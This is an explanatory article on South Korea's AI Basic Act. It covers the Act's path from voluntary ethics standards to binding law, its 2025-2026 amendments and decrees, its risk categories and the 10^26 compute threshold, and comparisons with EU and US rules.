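# South Korea's regulation of generative AI and AI-made misinformation

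## How Korean policy moved from ethics guidelines to a binding AI law

South Korea regulates generative AI, software that turns input data into new text, images, sound or video, through one general AI statute and several older laws on elections, online information and personal data. The general statute, the AI Basic Act (Act No. 20676), took effect on 22 January 2026. From 2020 until then, the government relied mainly on voluntary ethics standards and guidelines. Rules on misinformation developed separately, and the National Assembly, the country's parliament, used the election law to ban campaign deepfakes (AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to tell from real recordings). That ban has applied since 2024.

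Responsibility is similarly divided among several bodies. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) coordinates AI policy and enforces the AI Basic Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, other regulators will probably keep their own fields: the Personal Information Protection Commission (the privacy commission) handles personal data, the Korea Media Communications Commission (the media commission) communications, and the Korea Fair Trade Commission competition. The media commission replaced the Korea Communications Commission in 2025. The National Election Commission, a constitutional body, is responsible for campaign rules. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the President chairs, sits above the ministries and sets policy but does not enforce rules against companies. The National Human Rights Commission, which can only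 make recommendations, has commented on AI bills since 2020.

### Acts, decrees, notices and guidelines

A Korean framework act (*gibonbeop*) is an ordinary statute. The Assembly passes it, it binds everyone within its scope, and it does not rank above statutes such as the election law or the data protection law. It differs from other statutes by setting out goals, definitions, public bodies and plans for a whole policy field, while leaving much of the detail for later. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework act" but notes that "basic act" is more literal, which is why the same law goes by two English names.

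An enforcement decree is a presidential order that fills in the details of an act. Like the act, it is binding, but only on points the act delegates to it. Choi, Ko and colleagues observe in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* that the AI Basic Act leaves many technical details of companies' duties to its decree. A ministry notice ranks below a decree. It contains criteria or a list published by a minister, and it is binding where an act or decree has delegated that point to the minister. A guideline explains how an authority reads the law or what it would like firms to do. It creates no duty of its own, but a company that ignores one still takes a risk if a binding statute backs it.

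To apply the Act's rule on public purchasing, an official needs the Act, its enforcement decree and the science ministry's announcements. The Act requires state institutions to give AI products priority consideration when they buy. According to Asia Economy's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*, the draft decree of May 2026 defined these products as those that an industry association confirms use AI, plus any others that the ministry announces.

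The name of a Korean AI rule is a poor guide to its legal force. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced the rules on AI in online government services through an act, a decree and a set of ministry "guidelines" in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a report by Korean digital rights groups. The decree provides for the minister to set and publish the detailed criteria, so the guidelines have a legal basis that purely advisory guidance lacks. Yet agencies need only "strive" to guarantee citizens' right to refuse an automated service or demand an explanation. In April 2021, the interior ministry circulated a draft of a separate guide for officials introducing AI, which was still a draft at the end of 2024.

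### Voluntary standards, 2019 to 2022

The government published its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence on 17 December 2019. Writing for the Association for Progressive Communications, Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, described the strategy's approach as "allow first, regulate later". In practice, that meant an ethical code to guide companies' self-regulation.

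In November 2019, a lawmaker introduced a bill to promote the AI industry. According to the Asia Economy reporter Park, the Human Rights Commission responded in 2020 that any such law should also protect people against discrimination and surveillance. The bill lapsed when the 20th National Assembly ended. Official accounts begin the history of the AI Basic Act with a later bill, from July 2020.

South Korea adopted an ethics code before it had a binding AI law. In November 2020 the science ministry and a state research institute published a draft, which they meant all of society to follow voluntarily, according to Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*. The final National AI Ethics Standards followed on 23 December and carried no penalties. Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*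 describes "humanity" as their highest value, with three principles under it: human dignity, the public good of society, and the purposefulness of technology. The standards spelled these out in ten requirements, including privacy, respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. The OECD's database entry, *HUMAN-CENTERED NATIONAL GUIDELINES FOR AI ETHICS*, lists their aims as starting a public discussion and securing trust in the technology.

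The same month, a start-up launched the chatbot Iruda. Its hate speech and misuse of personal data soon became critics' standard example of what self-regulation had missed. The privacy commission could penalise the company, but only under the data protection law. In May 2021 the science ministry followed up the standards by adopting a strategy for trustworthy AI (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, 2026). Later that month, 120 civil society organisations called in a declaration for a statute instead. They wanted a national supervisory system, transparency and public participation, risk assessment, and a way for injured people to obtain redress.

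In May 2022, the Human Rights Commission issued its own guidelines on AI. According to Cho's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*, it recommended that the Prime Minister and the responsible ministers have public institutions follow them. This was still a recommendation, but it was addressed to the state as a user of AI as well as to industry.

### The 2023 bill and the guidance that filled the gap

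In February 2023 the Assembly's science committee took up a bill that merged several lawmakers' proposals and included the allow-first principle from the 2019 strategy. DataGuidance, a legal information service, noted that the bill also classed AI used in areas critical to life and safety as high-risk. Oh, writing for the APC, objected that the bill set no obligations or penalties to make providers control risks and gave people harmed by AI no remedy. The two descriptions are compatible, since a bill can create a high-risk class but attach few requirements to it.

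In July 2023, the Human Rights Commission asked the Assembly to remove the bill's allow-first principle. According to Oh, industry groups and parts of the press argued, by contrast, that the EU was regulating because it had fallen behind, and that Korea had no reason to hurry because it had large AI developers of its own in Naver and Kakao. The bill went no further and lapsed when the 21st Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

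Meanwhile ChatGPT had arrived, and the authorities wrote guidance under the powers they already had:

- The National Intelligence Service, which oversees the information security of public bodies, issued security guidelines on ChatGPT and similar tools in June 2023. It addressed ministries, local governments and public institutions, and warned their staff against entering non-public information. The guidelines placed no duty on private companies.
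- The privacy commission wrote for developers and service providers. It published a policy statement on AI and personal data in August 2023, a guide to the use of publicly available personal data in July 2024, and a guide to generative AI in August 2025. None of the three is binding, but the Personal Information Protection Act, which they interpret, is.
- The science ministry addressed developers too, with handbooks on building trustworthy AI, including a 2024 edition for services based on generative AI. Use of them was voluntary.
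- The Korea Communications Commission published guidelines on protecting users of generative AI services in February 2025, for both developers and service providers. These were also non-binding.

At a conference in June 2023, the privacy commission's chairman promised to move from detailed rules to principles and to regulate more lightly or heavily depending on risk, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's survey *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023). This gave firms some idea of how the regulator would read an existing statute, but it could not impose the duties a general AI law would, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The number of guidelines also grew, and by May 2026, Digital Today reported, the science ministry itself was concerned that it had become unclear how the various ministries' guidelines related to each other.

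### Nineteen bills become one Act

Members of the 22nd Assembly, which convened in mid-2024, introduced AI bills of their own. The science committee merged 19 of them into a single text and approved it unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly* gives the vote as 260 in favour and one against, with three abstentions.

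The Assembly passed the bill after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. Choi stresses in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that both main parties overwhelmingly supported the bill despite the turmoil. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, to take effect one year later.

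Agreement was easier because most of the Act is about promoting the industry. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the Act into three pillars. One provides for a master plan every three years, a national committee, and an AI Safety Institute to study risks. Another supports industry with research money, training data, data centres and help for small firms. The last sets transparency, safety and other duties for operators. Lawmakers put the promotional share at 80 to 90 per cent, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a Stimson Center paper by Seungmin Helen Lee (2026). The official list of article headings, published in English by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), makes that plausible. Of the amended Act's 46 articles, six (Articles 31 to 36) cover the duties on companies and the provisions tied directly to them, and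 three more cover investigations and penalties.

Critics saw the same balance as the Act's main fault. Chang and colleagues objected that it prohibits no AI system outright, defines high-impact AI narrowly, sets weak penalties, offers little redress and exempts defence and national security. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, the labour researcher 양 (2025) saw the Act as a mix of a European model based on basic rights and an American model based on industrial growth, with more weight on growth. He also noted that it has no provisions for particular fields such as social security, which it leaves to lower-level rules.

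Writing those rules took most of 2025. The ministry had promised a draft decree by the end of June but published it on 8 September, with 34 provisions. By then some lawmakers wanted to delay the duties, and a bill from April 2025 would have suspended several of them. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reported that the Human Rights Commission asked the Assembly's Speaker to treat the bill with caution. Another proposal would have delayed the Act until 2029. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, which Seungmin Helen Lee cites, 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply.

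In November 2025 the government announced a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry would not impose fines. The law's duties still took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026.

### What the amendments changed

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. On 30 December 2025, it passed a revision that combined nine bills, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. The government promulgated the revision on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311, and the changes took effect in two steps.

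The parts that needed no further rules began on 22 January. They turned the National AI Committee into the National AI Strategy Committee, with a stronger role in decisions, and added support for AI specialists. The rest had to wait for a revised decree, which the government approved on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Since 21 July 2026 the following have applied:

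- State institutions must give AI products and services priority consideration in their purchasing. Officials who buy or use them are not liable to their institution for resulting losses unless they acted with intent or gross negligence.
- Ministries can use a state-backed venture capital fund to invest in AI start-ups.
- The state and local governments can help people who cannot afford AI services to pay for them.

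The amendment also requires policymakers to take into account the views of "AI-vulnerable groups", people who have difficulty using AI products. The ministry's draft decree defined these groups broadly, covering people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, people on low incomes, job seekers, women returning from career breaks, farmers, fishers, and employees of small firms outside the Seoul area.

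None of this changed the duties on generative AI. The liability shield may even add to the risks, since it encourages officials to adopt tools whose failures they will not be personally liable for, except in cases of gross negligence. On the day the changes took effect, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that industry was still raising concerns about the criteria for high-impact AI, which the amendment did not change.

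The next revision, which the Cabinet approved on 13 October 2026, concerns training data and should take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation. *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과* (연, 2026) reports that those who produce AI training data in government projects will have to supply it to AI Hub, a public platform. They can withhold data on grounds that the decree will specify, including trade secrets, privacy, copyright and national security. The project operators judge whether an exception applies, so the amount of data supplied will depend on how strictly the decree defines the exceptions. A companion change to the data industry law requires public institutions to help build a single place to search public and private data, unless they have special reasons not to.

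More amendments to the Act are pending. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026 alone, some of them on labelling.

### New principles and a brake on new laws

Ethics guidelines remained part of Korean AI policy after the Act took effect. Article 27 provides for AI ethics principles, and on 24 August 2026 the government announced a set to succeed the 2020 standards. The new set keeps two of the three core values, human dignity and the common good, and replaces the third, the purposefulness of technology, with the sustainability of humanity. It also replaces the ten requirements with seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency.

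The ethics principles remain non-binding. The law professor Kyoungjin Choi told the Korea Times that there are "no sanctions for not following them", and an industry official told the paper that developers had to do most of what the principles ask anyway (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). The ministry plans examples and checklists for individual sectors, and Choi expects any practical effect to come from these. In the meantime, the principles offer a common reference point for the guidelines that individual ministries had issued. Companies' legal duties on transparency are set out in Article 31 and the decree.

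By autumn the government was worried about the number of new laws. Members of the 22nd Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee responded by adopting a legislative framework, described in 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Under the framework, if the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its lower-level rules before proposing a new one. They should also clarify existing standards for companies before adding duties.

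The framework has exceptions. The committee wants to consider a separate law for defence and national security first, because the AI Basic Act does not cover them. It also left room for a law on data centres and promised quick legislation where misuse of AI poses a real threat to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot address, which could include some harmful deepfakes. The committee will check whether ministries follow the framework. Assembly members can still introduce any bill, and judging by the 477 bills, they probably will.

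### The EU and US comparators

The European Union's AI Act is the foreign law most similar to Korea's. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions, including the main duties for high-risk systems, were originally due in August 2026. In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as reported by 송 (2026) in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, quoted in the article, objects that the delay does not remove the costs and that firms must still invest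 before they have seen the final specifications. Korea's duties for high-impact AI formally began almost two years before their EU equivalents, although the grace period narrows that lead.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed federal agencies and placed some reporting duties on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have passed their own laws instead. Colorado passed a law on high-risk automated decisions in 2024 and then postponed its start. In 2025 Texas banned AI systems designed for certain harmful purposes, and California required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. A proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive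 order that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and called for a legislative proposal to override conflicting state rules. The order cannot repeal state laws without a court ruling or an act of Congress, so companies operating in the US still have to work out their duties state by state.

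## Which AI systems the Basic Act covers and how it sorts them by risk

The AI Basic Act gives businesses that supply AI duties that depend on the kind of AI. Suppliers of generative AI have notice and labelling duties. Suppliers of high-impact AI, which is used in a listed field and may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights, have duties on risk management and human oversight. Suppliers of high-performance AI, meaning very large systems identified partly by the computing used to train them, have safety duties. A spam filter or film recommender normally belongs to none of these groups, so its supplier has no duties under this part of the Act.

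The Act defines AI broadly. In CSET's translation, AI is the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception and judgment. An "AI system" is anything based on AI that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some degree of autonomy and adaptability. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, asks the National Assembly in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to narrow the second definition to systems that create new governance problems. The breadth does little harm for most software, because the duties apply only to the three narrower groups. It matters more in the high-impact fields, where an old statistical credit-scoring model might count as an AI system alongside a modern neural network.

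### Operators and users

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which can be companies, individuals, government agencies or public institutions. The Act recognises two kinds of operator. Developers develop AI and provide it to others, and service operators use AI provided by a developer to offer AI products or services.

Shin & Kim give Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, as a service operator. Firms outside the technology business can also be service operators. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explained in an iNews24 column in August 2026 that an online shop becomes a service operator when it connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. The shop does not become an operator merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

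A "user" is anyone who receives an AI product or service. According to Shin & Kim, someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it is a user, even if the video is part of a business. Users have no labelling duty under the Act. It therefore does not regulate many of the people who make harmful deepfakes, only the suppliers of their tools.

Organisations that use AI on other people are harder to classify. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, gives the example of a hiring tool that one company develops, a second resells and a third uses to accept or reject a job applicant. EU law calls these four parties the provider, the distributor, the deployer and the affected person, and it requires the provider and the deployer to protect the applicant. Under the Korean science ministry's guidelines, the developer and the reseller are operators, but the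 recruiting company is a user, so it is one of the parties the operators must protect. The applicant gets little direct protection apart from an assessment of effects on basic rights, which operators must "endeavor" to carry out.

The ministry bases this reading on the word "provides" in the definition of a service operator. Its guideline excludes firms that use AI internally to develop what their own business needs, and firms whose product is AI-generated. According to Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, officials wanted to avoid regulating every industry that had adopted AI. He thinks they misread the Act. He argues that the phrase "by use of" and the EU law on which the Act was modeled both indicate that the term means deployers, and that it fits developers and resellers poorly. The guideline does not bind courts, which could agree with him. Park sits on the National AI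 Strategy Committee and has campaigned to amend the Act, so he is not neutral, but the committee's action plan also calls for changes to fix the allocation of roles.

CCIA (2025), a US trade association for technology companies, objected to the same definitions. It told the ministry that "AI business operator" was too broad and that the draft decree applied the term inconsistently. It asked the ministry to set separate duties for those who build AI systems and those who integrate them into services, and to define "user" as the person who finally receives the product. The law firm Cooley warns that the two Korean roles do not correspond to the EU's provider and deployer, so a company cannot assume its EU classification applies in Korea.

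Roles can also change after a sale, when a customer retrains a model or puts it to a use its developer never intended. Under EU law, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. Park finds no equivalent in the Korean Act or its guidelines. This is a practical problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Under the guidelines, developers should pass information to service operators, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who those operators are.

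### Foreign firms and the defence exclusion

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A US company that sells a chatbot subscription to customers in Seoul therefore has the same notice and labelling duties as Naver, even if it has no office in Korea. Larger foreign firms with no Korean office must also appoint a local representative.

The Act does not apply to AI that is developed and used solely for national defence or national security and is designated by the enforcement decree. A commercial translation model would still be covered even if the army also bought it, because its use would not be solely military. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

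### Three categories that overlap

Andrew Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes three regulatory tracks. The word is apt, because the categories are not steps from low to high risk. Each has its own test, and one system can meet several:

- An image generator for greeting cards is generative only.
- A self-driving car's control system is high-impact and will often not be generative.
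- A language model that interviews job applicants and rejects some of them without human involvement is both.
- A very large general-purpose model can be generative and high-performance at once, and a hiring service built on it could bring in the high-impact duties too.

When a system meets more than one test, the duties add up.

The test for generative AI is the simplest. A system qualifies if it imitates the structure and features of input data to produce text, sound, images, video or other output, regardless of the model's size or the harm it could do. A student's start-up that provides a small music generator to others is covered just as OpenAI is. A program that only sorts photographs into folders does not qualify, because it produces no new content. Most companies subject to the Act will probably fall into this category.

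### The high-impact test

Earlier versions of the bill used the term "high-risk" AI. The Assembly's science committee replaced that term when it merged the bills in November 2024, and Park traces the new one to a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. To fall into this category, a system must work in a field listed in Article 2 and be capable of seriously affecting life, physical safety or basic rights.

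The Act lists ten fields and allows the decree to add others. In January 2026 the science ministry published a guideline on which uses in each field it regards as high-impact. The table's right-hand column follows Park's summary of that guideline.

| Field in the Act | Uses the ministry's guideline counts |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water production | Fully automated water supply |
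| Provision and use of health care | Services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices, including digital ones | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations or arrests | Certain uses |
| Judgments that significantly affect a person's rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan screening | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
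| Transport vehicles, facilities and systems | Self-driving cars from Level 4 (no human driver needed under set conditions), self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain facilities |
| Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services or charges | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, rank or cost |
| Student assessment from early childhood to secondary school | Level tests, student records and examinations in primary and secondary school |

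The left-hand column is law and the right-hand column is the ministry's interpretation of it, and the two differ widely. For instance, the Act's entry on hiring does not contain the words "fully automated", but under the guideline a tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter would usually fall outside the high-impact category. Park reports that the ministry said in January 2026 that few systems other than self-driving cars at Level 4 or above qualified at the time, and that it presented the high-impact rules as preparation for future risks.

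A system must pass both steps to qualify. A chatbot that books hospital appointments works in health care, but it would probably fail the second step because its mistakes will rarely do more than waste a patient's time. An automated trading service could lose someone's savings, but the Act does not name investment as a field, so the service would qualify only if its decisions counted as "judgments" affecting a person's rights or obligations.

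How strict the second step is depends partly on how one reads a short phrase. In CSET's translation, the system must have the potential for a significant impact. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) gives two alternatives, a significant impact or a risk to life, safety or basic rights. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) gives the same two when describing the ministry's draft guideline. If any risk were enough, almost every system in a listed field would meet the second step. That reading is unlikely to be applied in practice for now, because the ministry's list is narrow.

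Article 33 requires operators to review for themselves whether a system is high-impact before they provide it. If they are unsure, they can ask the science ministry, which must then give a decision and can set up an expert committee for advice. Because asking is optional, an operator that misclassifies its system without asking may never come to the ministry's attention. A separate procedure, introduced in July 2026 for public purchasing, confirms that a product uses AI.

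The ministry's guidance assigns this review to developers, although the Act refers to operators in general. This suits a company that sells a finished hiring tool better than the developer of a general-purpose model, which cannot foresee every way its customers will use the model. In October 2025, the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies, asked the ministry to apply the high-impact rules to complete systems, not to the models inside them. Park writes that the final guidelines still do not settle whether general-purpose models are exempt.

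Other doubts remained in November 2026. ZDNet Korea reported that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, asked at a Seoul seminar that month whether the entry that mentions loan screening also covers insurance pricing and automated investment, and how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring. The entry is open-ended because the Act introduces hiring and loans with "such as". Kang asked for a clearer list so that companies can predict whether a service is covered, but did not want all these services in the category.

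Having a person make the final decision does not by itself determine whether an AI system is high-impact. If AI scores a loan applicant and an employee signs the decision, the company has to work out how far the score determined the result. An employee who approves every recommendation in a few seconds adds little protection. According to Kang, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may not be high-impact in law.

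### A bank that screens loans with its own AI

Kang's main example was a financial company that builds its own AI to screen loans. The company could argue that it is not an operator, and so has no duties under the Act, even though the Act names loan screening as a high-impact use.

The argument is that the bank is neither kind of operator. A developer must both develop AI and provide it, but the bank uses its AI internally and provides loans. A service operator must provide an AI product or service using AI that a developer has provided, but the bank's product is a loan and no outside developer is involved. If the argument is right, the bank has no high-impact duties and need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang pointed out that people unaware of the AI assessment can hardly challenge the result or seek redress.

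The ministry's guideline supports the bank's position because it excludes firms that use AI internally for their own business, and so does the word "provides". The bank's argument that the AI is its own is weaker, because a firm can apparently be a service operator with AI it made itself. In Park's hiring example, the ministry treats the company that builds and sells the tool as both a developer and a service operator.

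The list of high-impact fields suggests that the Act covers the bank. Lenders screen loans, and it would be strange for the Assembly to list that activity but leave out most of those who do it. This argument is good but not decisive, because the entry would still cover companies that sell screening software even if it excluded banks. The bank's position also depends on how it uses the system. If customers apply through an app that gives an automated decision within seconds, the bank is plausibly providing them with an AI service. That is harder to argue if a loan officer consults the score in a back office.

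Under the bank's reading, the law would treat identical software differently depending on whether a bank bought it or built it in-house. The vendor of the bought system would be an operator and the bank its protected user, while the in-house system would have no operator. Applicants would face the same risk at both banks, and neither bank would have duties as a deployer, even though it makes the decision. Kang did not conclude that in-house AI is exempt, and asked for amendments to rule out that reading.

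EU law closes this gap by defining "provider" to include a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even if no one else uses it. The EU's high-risk list includes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A bank in Frankfurt therefore could not avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that it does not "provide" its system to others, although those duties will not start until December 2027. Korean applicants do have some protection under the Personal Information Protection Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, a right to refuse them. These rights are less useful once a loan officer takes part in the decision.

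### High-performance AI and the 10^26 threshold

Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties on operators of systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a level set by decree. Under Article 24 of the decree, a system must meet all of these conditions:

- Its cumulative training computation is at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
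- Its level of risk is such that it could have a broad and significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the same combination. The second and third conditions can only narrow the category. A dangerous system trained with less computation is excluded, as is one that passes the threshold but has fallen behind the state of the art. The Act itself mentions only computation, so the decree gives operators more grounds to argue that the duties don't apply to them.

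Engineers often estimate training computation with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments or other units of data the developer trains the model on. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

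A model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) has an estimated training compute of 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25. This is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 60 per cent of Korea's threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would reach Korea's threshold with about 33 trillion tokens. Further training after the first run also adds to the cumulative total.

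A model's total number of parameters can overstate its training compute, because many models activate only some of their parameters for each token and the formula uses only the active ones. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is also below the EU threshold.

Few models were thought to exceed the Korean threshold when it took effect. Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model exceeded it. He cited the research group Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10^26), but called such figures speculative.

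The ministry can hardly use estimates like these to decide which models qualify, so it will need figures from the developers. A fixed threshold will also cover a smaller share of the models with a given level of ability over time, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less computation.

Park also objects that the threshold measures only training computation, although models can now gain a great deal from computation during use, when they reason at length or act as agents. ITIF argued in 2025 that compute thresholds create paperwork more than accountability. The case for thresholds is mainly practical, because a developer can calculate the number before release and smaller companies know that they are exempt. A figure other than 10^26 could offer both advantages. The government can lower the figure or add a capability test for models below it, although such a test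 might require amending the Act, which mentions only computation.

Article 32 drew partly on a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. California's later law, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure as Korea's, 10^26. New York's legislature also chose that figure when it passed the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, in June 2025.

| Law | Training computation | Other conditions |
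|---|---|---|
| Korea, enforcement decree | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology, and a possible broad and significant impact |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | None for the presumption of systemic risk; the provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the line |
| California | More than 10^26 | The fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
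| New York, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million; also covered models distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million |

New York's original text covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of an expensive one, a method called distillation. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's, including the $500 million revenue test. Under the version on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a buyer who acquires all rights in a frontier model also takes over the legal role of large developer.

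A revenue test exempts small firms and universities but does not extend coverage to capable models trained with less computation. California and New York use the same computation threshold as Korea, so a capable model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations falls below it in all three places. The EU's lower threshold would cover that model. It also covers more models that pose no unusual risk, but the EU's rules offer a way to remove models that were wrongly included and add those that were wrongly left out.

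### The EU tiers beside the Korean categories

The EU's AI Act is usually described as having four levels of risk. Prohibited practices are the highest level, followed by high-risk systems and then systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfake tools. Everything else is minimal-risk and largely unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. As in Korea, a system can fall under several sets of rules at once.

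Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that an EU company's duties depend on its role as well as on the system. The Korean Act leaves most of that division of duties to guidelines. The EU also requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, even if the models pose no systemic risk. Korea has no corresponding duties for developers of general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations, although they must still comply with the rules on generative AI.

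High-impact and high-risk AI are close relatives. The EU has two routes into its category. One covers products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The other is a list of eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
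- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Korea's Basic Act does not list the courts, elections or migration separately, though its category for public decisions might cover some of these uses. It names energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport, which EU law covers under critical infrastructure and product safety.

The two laws also treat human involvement differently. An AI system in one of the EU's eight areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares a human assessment. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, so a tool that scores loan applicants normally remains high-risk even if an employee makes the final decision. Korea has no such rule in its Act and relies instead on the guideline, which distinguishes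 fully automated uses from others.

### The missing prohibited tier

The clearest difference between the two laws is that the Korean Act bans no AI practices. The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight in its top risk tier: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting individual crimes from profiling alone, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, recognising emotions at work or in education, inferring certain sensitive traits from biometric data, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. Several of these bans have exceptions.

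According to Park, Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, pressed for a tier of prohibited AI systems like the EU's. They regarded such prohibitions as essential to protecting basic rights. The National Human Rights Commission largely supported the groups' wider demands.

Their argument is strongest for harms that better management would not prevent. The high-impact rules require an operator to plan for risks, provide for human oversight and keep records. A public body could do all of this and still use a social scoring system to rank citizens in a way that the EU considers unacceptable. The ministry can order an operator to stop or correct a violation, but it has no violation to act on if the operator meets every duty. Emotion recognition in the workplace is an even clearer example. If an employer uses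 it to monitor staff rather than to hire them, the system may not be high-impact, and under the ministry's reading the employer is probably only a user.

Opponents of a general ban point out that other laws already prohibit much harmful conduct, whatever technology is involved. Park argues that the harms of AI vary widely between fields and are hard to separate from older kinds of harm, so one set of rules for all fields tends to regulate too much and duplicate existing law. He objects to EU-style general regulation as a whole, but his argument applies especially to bans, because a badly drawn ban removes useful systems along with harmful ones. The EU's exceptions to its own bans, such as the one for police searching for missing persons, suggest how hard it is to define what should be banned. Korea also has more to lose commercially than many countries, because Naver and Kakao still compete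 with the large US platforms in the Korean market.

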